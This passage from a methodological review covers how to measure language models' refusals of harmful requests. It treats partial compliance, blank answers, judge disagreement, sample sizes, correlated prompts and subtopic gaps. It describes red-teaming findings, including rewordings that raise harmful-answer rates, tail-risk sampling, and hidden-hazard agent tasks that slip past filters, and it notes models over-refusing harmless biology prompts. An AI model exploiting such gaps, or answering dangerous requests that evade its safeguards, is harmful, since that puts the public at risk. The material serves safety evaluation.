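All of these rates depend on sorting the answers into refusals and failures. The simplest scoring is binary, but many answers fall in between. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) includes a four-step scale for how much of the request an answer provides: none, an alternative that the model chose instead, part, or all. Under BioTIER's definition of refusal, "none" and "alternative" are refusals, while "part" and "all" are failures. A team that records the four steps can still calculate a binary rate, and can recalculate it later if someone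 disputes the cutoff.

The scale also needs written rules for answers that fit none of its steps. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, a reply that only asks the user to clarify an unclear but harmless question counts as neither compliance nor refusal.

Models often give partial help with a warning. Weidener and colleagues sorted answers into five classes, including partial compliance, in which the model addresses the task but hedges and leaves out substantial elements. Nine of the 18 frontier models (not counting Llama) refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro partially complied with 64.3%. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt outright but partially complied with 36.2%.

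A binary score has to count all partially compliant answers as either refusals or compliance, and either choice could be wrong. Weidener and colleagues point out that partial compliance can mean a complete protocol with a disclaimer on top or a redirection to something related but harmless. They didn't examine how useful the answers were, so the nine models may be providing a lot of useful help or very little.

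The cutoff for counting an answer as harmful matters as much as the categories. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had a language model rate 1,040 answers for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports two rates, one for answers with any unsafe medical content, however hedged, and one for concrete step-by-step guidance that someone could act on. That seems better than arguing over a single threshold. If the first rate is high and the second low, the model is talking too freely about the subject but rarely giving instructions.

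Wan and colleagues also distinguish following a request from producing something that could cause harm. They labelled steps towards a weapon as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, but a fake news story only if somebody might believe it. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which some automated evaluators labelled harmful and others didn't. Most researchers use whatever definition of harmfulness their tools come with. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five had their own definition and 23 had none.

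### Filter blocks and empty answers

An empty answer is harder to classify than a block that the system reports, because the cause may be a filter, a fault or a model that reached its output limit before finishing.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a model's safety ranking can depend on how blank answers are scored. They sent 200 questions about chemistry and biology to each of 12 models and calculated an expected harm score, which is the share of questions the model answered multiplied by the average severity of its answers on a 100-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 1% of the questions in words and returned a blank for another 17%. Its score is 63.9, the third safest of the 12, if the blanks count as refusals, and 77.2, the most dangerous, if they count as answers of average severity.

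For an ordinary user, an empty answer is as unhelpful as a refusal, so the lower score describes the service better. The higher score is a warning about what might happen if the company changed the filter. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) uses a third convention, keeping empty answers in the total but not counting them as explicit refusals. This lowers the refusal rate of any model whose filter blocks many answers.

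Even a single benchmark can define refusal inconsistently. RefusalBench's main results count direct and indirect refusals, but according to its supplement, the main definition also includes off-topic and empty answers. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on benign prompts is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement, probably because the definitions differ.

Testers can avoid most of this trouble by recording whether the model withheld an answer and, separately, how it did so. If an answer is empty, they should send the prompt again and check whether the developer's interface reports a block. They should also publish the number of empty answers that remain unexplained. A cluster of empty answers in one subtopic may mean that a filter covers that subtopic but the model's own refusals don't.

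### One judge or several

A test with thousands of answers usually needs an automated judge. The crudest kind searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When Zhou and colleagues tried one, it labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe, while a language model labelled around 10% unsafe. The language model's labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 185 answers.

Other automated judges do less well. Wan and colleagues gave the same answers to eight evaluators from the research literature. The share judged harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model tested, while one human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, processes the answer without the request and flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

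Using several judges may make the scoring more reliable. Weidener and colleagues had three language models from different companies classify each answer and took the majority label. The judges agreed well. All three differed in 2% of cases, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal, not whether the answer was a refusal.

In a later check with a different panel, one of the three judges labelled 58.1% of the answers as empty or off-topic, while the other two did so for 17.3% and 10.5%. A manual review found that the answers were long and technical. DeepSeek R1 with no system prompt appeared to refuse 93.3% of prompts when that label was counted as a refusal, and 15.0% when it was not. The panel settled three-way ties in favour of the most restrictive label, a rule that makes this kind of error worse.

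*aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on conversations about mental health, argues against averaging judges' scores because if one judge is an outlier on the most dangerous answers, its error carries into the average. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which a panel of judges did no better than the best single judge.

High agreement can be misleading as well. Suppose two judges each call 95% of answers safe, choosing at random. They will agree on

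0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of the answers while knowing nothing. Chance-corrected measures subtract this from the observed agreement and divide by the most that was left to gain. Two judges who agree on 90.5% then score 0, and two who agree on 98% score (98 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) = 0.79.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge whether answers were safe. On violence and similar subjects, the judges agreed on 92% of the English answers, with a chance-corrected score of 0.60. On advice and decisions in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed on 74%, but the corrected score was −0.04, no better than guessing. One judge called most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. The judges had different standards, and adding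 another judge wouldn't have settled which standard was right.

The same judges scored 0.90 on the narrower question of whether a model had refused a violent request. So it helps to ask a judge something specific, such as whether the answer contains the requested item, and to avoid the word "safe".

### When the judge needs to know the subject

Anyone can tell when a model has returned nothing or declined, but judging whether an answer gave away something that matters can take knowledge of the subject. A reader who has never cooked may be impressed by a long, confident soufflé recipe that is useless because it never mentions beating the egg whites. A two-line answer that declines to give the recipe but mentions beating the egg whites may tell a struggling cook the one thing they were missing.

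Language models often make the first mistake when they judge answers. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful. They tested nearly 20 automated measures on more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and answers. Language-model judges tended to overrate the harm in answers that agreed to help but supplied nothing useful, even when their instructions said to treat such answers as harmless. Two older measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer did better.

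People also have trouble judging answers outside their own field. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study could tell whether code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

The best direct comparison of experts with an automated judge comes from Jin and colleagues. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 single answers and 50 conversations in which an automated attacker pressed a model for dangerous material. The specialists agreed closely, although one was consistently stricter. The automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the items in a broadly similar order but gave very different scores. It rated the models' resistance in the conversations 23.8 points out of 100 higher than the experts did, with the largest error in the conversations the experts considered least safe. It also rated the single answers as 18.4 points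 more harmful than the experts did.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better. The result still matters for coverage, which depends on whether each subtopic reaches a fixed refusal rate. A judge that is too lenient or too harsh can still rank models correctly, but it will misjudge whether some subtopics reach that rate.

Experts should read more than the answers on which automated judges disagree, though they don't need to read everything. In RefusalBench, an expert reviewed a tenth of the 257 answers on which its three automated judges disagreed, or about 26 out of more than 12,000. If all three judges had mistaken a vague but revealing answer for a refusal, nobody would have noticed. Experts should instead review every partial answer and a random sample of the ones that looked clear.

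Experts can also help before the test by writing down, for each prompt, the details that would make an answer dangerous. A non-expert or a language model can then look for those details instead of judging danger in general. Yang and colleagues' word-counting measures were successful, which suggests that it helps to have something to compare answers with. The list must be kept secret because an attacker could use it as a guide to what they need. A grader relying on it will also miss an answer that achieves the same harm by a method the expert didn't foresee.

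## Deciding how many prompts each subtopic needs

In the invented fraud example, the team writes 30 harmful prompts for each of its ten subtopics and sends each prompt once. The model refuses 29 of 30 prompts in each of nine subtopics, but only 9 of 30 in the tenth, charity fraud. Overall, it refuses 270 of 300, or 90%. Before acting on these figures, the team needs to know how much they might change with another 300 prompts, and whether 30 per subtopic was enough.

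### The uncertainty in a refusal rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured rate. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for rates close to 100%. For 29 refusals out of 30, it gives 90% to 103%. For 30 out of 30, it gives exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain after 30 prompts.

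Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for small yes-or-no tests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) gives the Wilson formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

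centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))

For charity fraud, p is 0.3 and n is 30, so the centre is 0.323 and the half-width is 0.156. The interval runs from about 17% to 48%. For each of the other nine subtopics, the interval runs from about 83% to 99%.

Charity fraud is clearly worse than the other nine subtopics and fails at a required refusal rate of either 80% or 95%. The other nine pass at 80%, but the team can't say that any of them meets 95%, because a rate of 83% is still plausible for each.

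The Wilson interval can be slightly too narrow for very small subtopics. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that how often the interval contained the true rate was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, but fell to 89% with 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. This combination is fairly ordinary in refusal testing, although the paper calls it extreme. Some BioTIER themes have only five prompts, and good models refuse nearly everything in most of them.

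Intervals don't correct for unrepresentative prompts. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this with conversations that users had rated for satisfaction. They drew samples in which answers the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as other answers. The resulting error didn't go away as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. Likewise, if a fraud team writes only blunt prompts, adding more of them will make the refusal rate for blunt prompts more precise but won't correct the estimate for fraud as a whole.

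### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the model had refused all 30 prompts in some subtopic. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of 30 refusals in a row is (1 − f)³⁰. The zero-failure bound is the value of f at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 30, f is 9.5%, so a model that refuses all 30 prompts could still answer almost one harmful request in ten. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same value for f.

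To find how many prompts will rule out a given failure rate, the team can solve the same equation for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts per subtopic, all refused | Total for ten subtopics | Chance that 30 prompts show no failure at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 21% |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 97% |

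Smaller tests miss more. Ten prompts will miss a 5% failure rate 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6.

Large gaps take far fewer prompts to find. If a model refuses 30% of requests in a subtopic, the chance that it refuses five independent prompts in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A team looking for gaps as bad as charity fraud should therefore try a few prompts in each of many subtopics before using hundreds on any one of them.

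Showing that the model refuses reliably enough in a subtopic is much harder. Nine of the team's subtopics already have one failure each, which raises the number of prompts needed to show a refusal rate of at least 95% from 59 to 93. Each of the nine therefore needs 63 more prompts, or 567 in all, with no further failures. A model that refuses 97% of requests would get through the extra 63 in a given subtopic without a failure only about 15% of the time. The team also has to set the total in advance, because if it keeps adding prompts until the result looks good, it will pass subtopics that should fail.

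### What a clean result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares the chance of a clean result if the model's failure rate is some worrying figure with the chance if the rate is half that. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is

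(0.99 ÷ 0.995)⁵²⁰ = 0.073.

Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59% of the time.

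A clean result is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds with a given number of prompts. If a tester can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher of the two failure rates being compared once that rate is below about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for failures this rare and rely on other evidence. The limit depends on the scoring rule, because a stricter judge counts more answers as failures and may raise the rate enough to test.

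Kaur also calculates that at a 1% failure rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so both results favour the lower rate. Below a rate of about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

The argument also applies to red teams that adapt as they go, but a whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each chosen in response to the last answer. If, for illustration, such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts do at a failure rate of 0.1%. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a team has to try its method on a model known to have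 the weakness, and Kaur finds that laboratories hardly ever report this rate.

### Prompts that are nearly the same

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, which is not true of AdvBench. *LJ-Bench* (2026) found that most of AdvBench's 24 questions about bombs are very similar, often differing by a word or two. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured similarity across the whole of AdvBench and counted only about 11% of the prompts as unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same number of school mathematics problems.

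Related prompts count for less because the model is likely to treat them alike. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. A ρ of 0 means that answers within a group are no more alike than answers to unrelated prompts, and a ρ of 1 means that they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts.

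Suppose the fraud team had written one request for each subtopic and reworded it 29 times. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 prompts provide as much information as about 77 independent ones, or fewer than eight per subtopic. For the zero-failure bound, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which accounts for the correlation, over putting the reduced prompt count into the usual formula. With this model, 30 refusals out of 30 rule out only failure rates above about 21%, compared with 9.5% if the prompts were independent.

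Measured correlations vary widely. In *FUSE*, Jin and colleagues found that 162 of their 200 chemistry and biology questions were effectively unique, so intervals that assumed 200 independent questions were too narrow by a factor of only 1.11. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation near 0.9. Its design effect is about 40, so the whole benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error is 7.5 percentage points instead of 1.2.

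AdvBench probably lies between these two. If only the 11% of prompts that are unique counted, it would be worth about 57 prompts, and a clean result would rule out failure rates above 5.1%, not the 0.57% that Kaur calculates for 520 independent prompts. Counting only unique prompts is too pessimistic, because near-duplicates carry some information. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a request sometimes changes whether the model answers it. Kaur acknowledges the duplication and notes that it makes clean results weaker, so the impossibility result still holds. But the claim that 520 prompts are plenty at a 1% failure rate is doubtful for AdvBench.

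Engineers have the same problem with software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that wrongly assuming tests are independent sometimes hardly matters and sometimes makes reliability claims dangerously optimistic. It also found that when an assessor doubts the tests are independent, a run with no failures can give less confidence than a run with some. Presumably this is because a perfect run could be one test repeated many times, whereas a mix of passes and failures shows that the tests differ.

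The team can remedy this by writing more distinct requests. If it writes ten requests per subtopic and words each in three ways, m falls to 3. With the same ρ, the design effect is 1.2 and 30 prompts count as 25. Matched prompts don't cause the problem if the team uses each of many templates once in every subtopic.

### The same prompt again, or a new one

Models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may be answered the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single answer matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of the prompts, and reaching 95% took at least three answers per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models that scored similarly on a few answers per prompt could have quite different failure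 rates when each prompt was repeated many times.

Thirty answers to one prompt measure how reliably the model refuses that prompt, not how well its refusals cover a subtopic. Answers to the same prompt are also correlated. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, this correlation was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. At that correlation, ten prompts sent three times each give about as much information as 20 independent answers, while 30 different prompts sent once each could give as much as 30.

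*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared two ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Sending every question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings. Refusals may behave differently, but the case for new prompts is probably at least as strong when the aim is to find gaps.

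A team that samples several answers per prompt has to say whether it counted prompts or answers. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports a harmful result for four of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. As Kaur points out, readers can't calculate from this what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, even though answers are what users receive.

Repeated sampling is the right way to find rare failures on a known request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

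These models have no topic gaps in most of what they were asked. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts still has a refusal rate of 99.99%, which would pass any threshold a coverage test is likely to set. Such failures matter because a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day in a service that gets a million such requests daily.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 samples every time. They make an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This gives an unbiased estimate of the original's failure rate, and about 500 samples are enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems.

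Their results also show why testers can learn more from rewording a request than from repeating it. They had another model reword the requests in 25 ordinary ways. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A tester could have repeated the original wording for years without getting a harmful answer.

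In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) look for harmful answers that a model nearly gave. Their method follows the most likely alternatives at each step of an answer and adds up the probability of the continuations that a judge labels harmful. On 100 harmful requests with no attack applied, four small models refused every time when giving their most likely answer. The probability of a harmful continuation was 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for Mistral 7B.

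This large difference between models with identical scores could help a team decide where to send more prompts. But the method follows only the first eight tokens, or pieces of words. A model can begin to comply in eight tokens but can hardly supply anything dangerous, so the 21% doesn't measure how often answers reveal dangerous information.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from prompts they haven't tried. If a share s of prompts has a failure chance above some limit, the chance of meeting at least one such prompt among n new ones is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 1% and n = 100, that is 63%. The forecasts worked well when they estimated s from 30% of their reworded prompts and tested the forecasts on the rest. However, the split was random and each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a new version of a request already in the first group. The test therefore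 doesn't show whether the method can forecast failures in subtopics nobody has tried.

### Testing many subtopics at once

The more subtopics a team tests, the more likely one of them is to look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 95% in all ten fraud subtopics, and the team flags any subtopic with four or more failures in 30 prompts. Each subtopic has a 6% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the ten is 47%.

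The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the chance for each subtopic must be below 0.5%, which here means flagging only subtopics with six or more failures. Charity fraud, with 21 failures, is still flagged. At the matching 99.5% confidence level, its Wilson interval is 13% to 55%, while the other subtopics' intervals start at 74%.

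The correction makes smaller gaps harder to find. A subtopic with a true failure rate of 15% has a 68% chance of showing four or more failures, but only a 29% chance of showing six or more. Flagging subtopics at four failures and then retesting them with 30 new prompts would be better. Requiring at least four failures both times keeps the overall false alarm rate below 4% and catches the 15% subtopic 46% of the time. A team that has time to investigate a few false alarms could instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged subtopics that are false alarms.

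Retesting also corrects the first test's tendency to make the worst subtopic look worse than it is. If a model's true refusal rate is 90% in each of ten subtopics, and each is tested with 30 prompts, the lowest measured rate will average about 81%. The lowest score is partly due to chance, so it will usually rise on a second test even if nobody has changed the model.

### Partial pooling and the worst subtopic

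Partial pooling deals with small samples by letting subtopics share information. It moves each subtopic's rate towards the average, and moves it further if the subtopic has few prompts. In the simplest form of the model that Kawano and colleagues use,

pooled rate = γ × subtopic's rate + (1 − γ) × average, with γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d).

Here σ² measures how much true rates vary between subtopics, and d is the sampling variance of the subtopic's own rate. With many prompts, d is small, γ is close to 1, and the adjustment hardly changes the rate. Kawano and colleagues tested a fuller version on two datasets where they knew every outcome, and found it more accurate than estimating each category separately. Another version follows a taxonomy, so that the estimate for a narrow type of request draws mostly on data from its own subtopic. This would help the fraud team, which has only seven or eight prompts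 for each of its 40 narrower types.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend such models for tests with fewer than 20 results per group, and argue that the models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons. Pooling may help with the worst group in particular. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated drug trials and found that estimates for the subgroup that looked worst were considerably less accurate without pooling.

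But pooling can hide the gap a team is looking for. In the fraud example, σ² is about 0.043 and d for charity fraud is 0.007, so γ is 0.86 and the pooled refusal rate is about 38% instead of 30%. If the team had sent only ten charity prompts and seen three refusals, the pooled rate would be about 50%. The method is based on the assumption that true rates are scattered evenly around an average, which doesn't hold when nine subtopics are good and one is terrible. Other versions shrink small differences but leave large ones mostly unchanged. In the drug simulations, one such version identified the worst subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary version. The team can use pooling to judge which moderate differences are real, but it should always publish the unpooled rates as well.

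Adding a confidence interval to the overall average doesn't reveal a weak subtopic either. The team's model refused 270 of 300 prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 86% to 93%, but a model that refused 27 of 30 in every subtopic would have the same average and interval. To tell the two models apart, a reader needs the worst subtopic's refusal rate, with its interval, and a measure of the spread between subtopics. The team's model refused 30% of prompts in its worst subtopic (17% to 48%), and its subtopic rates have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The other model's worst rate would be 90% (74% to 97%), with a standard deviation of zero.

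## Finding where refusals stop, and why

Marshall and colleagues published some of BioTIER's results by theme, and these show a real case of poor refusal on one subtopic despite a good average. Between April and June 2026, they sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. The models' refusal rates on the harmful prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%.

### The theme that almost every model answered

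The theme-level tables count a harmful prompt as answered if the model refused it in six or fewer of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.6 answered 14 harmful prompts, and the next three models, all versions of Claude Opus, answered 20 to 24. One theme accounts for 42% to 45% of each model's errors, though it has only 12 prompts, 3% of the total. Marshall and colleagues label it CA-1 and withhold its subject for safety.

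| Model | Harmful prompts answered, of 398 | Answered in CA-1, of 12 | Refused in CA-1 | Refused in the other 28 themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 50% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 9 | 25% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 10 | 17% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 10 | 17% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 86 | 11 | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 9 | 25% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 137 | 12 | 0% | 68% |
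| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 379 | 12 | 0% | 5% |

The problem barely shows in the overall averages. If Opus 4.8 refused every harmful prompt in CA-1, the share of all harmful prompts it refused would rise from 94.5% to 97%. No other theme does nearly as badly as CA-1 in any of the four Claude models. The next worst result is two prompts answered out of nine.

With a required refusal rate of 90%, Sonnet 4.6 passes in 27 of the 29 harmful themes, so its measured refusal coverage is 93%. With a required rate of 95%, it passes in 25 themes, or 86%. Some passes and failures depend on very few prompts. For example, Opus 4.6 fails one theme at 90% because it answered one of six prompts.

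Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts in the CA-1 theme, and none answered fewer than six. However, 29 of those 36 also answered at least half of all the harmful prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly everything, so CA-1 is hardly a gap in its refusals. The other seven of the 36, all from OpenAI, are better evidence of a gap, because they refused most of the harmful prompts but none in CA-1.

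Chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 17% and 97%, even on 12 prompts. The 95% Wilson interval for Opus 4.8's refusal rate in CA-1 runs from about 5% to 45%, and for Sonnet 4.6's from 25% to 75%. But testing 52 models doesn't make up for having only 12 prompts. Every model received the same ones, so if those 12 were vaguer or milder than the rest, nearly every model would answer them and the theme would look like a gap. Three rounds of expert review make this less likely. A second set of prompts on the same theme, written by different experts, would be a better check than testing another 52 models.

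A general lack of caution does not explain the result either, because Sonnet 4.6 also refused many harmless prompts close to dangerous subjects, including five of the six about how pathogens evolve. Any explanation of the gap has to account for why the model was too strict in one part of biology and too lenient in another.

Later BioTIER results have less detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, compares 13 open models, including Beam, the first model from the company Reflection. Beam refused 64.6% of the harmful prompts, the second-highest rate after Muse Glimmer's 77.1%, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. It refused 62.9% of the prompts about catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about research with both valuable and dangerous uses. It should refuse prompts about catastrophic harm more often, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

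The report gives no results by theme, so readers can't tell whether Beam shares the CA-1 gap. Answering all 12 prompts lowers a model's overall score by only three percentage points. The scores are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 47.1% of the harmful prompts in Marshall and colleagues' test and 61.3% in Reflection's. Reflection's test used three different judges and ran each prompt three times instead of ten. Beam's rank among the 13 is probably more reliable than its score.

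### Uneven refusals in other subjects

Zeng and colleagues had already found variation within a single category in AIR-Bench 2024, where results for hate speech differed between targeted groups. The models they tested are long out of date, but CA-1 shows the same kind of unevenness in 2026, in a much more technical domain.

Differences between whole domains can be as large. The 16 models that Li and colleagues tested withheld what the user wanted for 95% of requests about violent crime and 92% of those about sex-related crime, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice in fields such as medicine and law.

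Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBENCH*, compared models' refusals across six sciences. They collected hazards from regulations and international standards, had a language model write requests about them, and chose 500 for each science. They tested 26 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without extended reasoning. They counted an answer as a violation unless the model refused, whether or not it also gave safe general guidance.

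| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6% | 12.8% | 25.6% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 34.2% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 96.4% | 87.2% | 80.6% |

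Pharmacology had the highest violation rate in 24 of the 26 cases. GPT-5 gave violating answers four times as often there as in physics. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates matter less now than the pattern.

Requests about medicines often resemble legitimate questions from patients, pharmacists and students, so developers have more to lose by refusing them. This is a likelier reason for models' weakness in some domains than the one Jiang and colleagues suggest, which is that earlier safety benchmarks neglected those domains. Their own comparison of five earlier benchmarks doesn't fit that explanation very well. None of the five covered pharmacology or psychology as a subject, but GPT-5 did nearly as well in psychology as in biology. One of the five covered medicine, where GPT-5 did badly.

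How Jiang and colleagues built the prompts could also explain some of the difference. They told the model that wrote the prompts to avoid alarming words and to make each request look innocent to a non-expert. They also left out hazards for which none of three small, weakly protected models gave a harmful answer. Both steps make violations more common than they would be in a sample of plain requests, and the effect may be larger in some sciences than in others. The prompts probably don't explain all of a fourfold difference, but measuring their share would require prompts matched across subjects.

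### Do models react to the danger or to the words?

A model might refuse requests that contain alarming words and answer dangerous ones that don't. This would explain both of Sonnet 4.6's errors if pathogen evolution is a harmless subject that uses alarming words and CA-1 is a dangerous one that doesn't.

BioTIER offers weak evidence that famous names may help to trigger refusals. All 52 models refused the same ten harmful prompts in at least seven of ten runs. Seven of those ten prompts concern pathogens or toxins on official control lists, compared with 44% of all the harmful prompts. This could be chance, since ten harmful prompts picked at random would include seven or more such prompts about 9% of the time. The models may also have refused these prompts because requests about notorious pathogens are more dangerous, rather than because the names are famous.

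*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) examines the question with tasks for AI agents, which are models that work through a job in steps using files and software. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 red-team tasks that conceal a hazard. The routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen". One asks for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as a researcher developing an antivenom might. A red-team task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent has to examine an attached file to discover that it is toxic.

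Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a program that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. The two rates were strongly correlated across configurations (r = 0.91), which the researchers take as a sign of "a single underlying trigger: surface text".

The correlation doesn't prove that, because some configurations refuse more of everything and so have high rates on both sets, whatever their reasons. Three models that ignored the request and refused at random, at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, would produce a correlation close to 1 between the two sets, though none of them would be reacting to any word. Three models that understood the biology perfectly but differed in strictness could also produce a high correlation.

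The 16 configurations aren't independent evidence either, because they use ten models from four companies, and half the configurations run a Claude model. If one company's filter is strict and another's is lenient, configurations that use the same company's models will have similar results on both sets.

Better evidence is that nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team ones, even though the red-team tasks were more dangerous. Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters, before the agent had done any work. But the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning words and put the hazards where a quick reading of the request wouldn't reveal them. The result shows that filters miss hidden hazards. It is much weaker evidence about topic gaps, where the request is plain.

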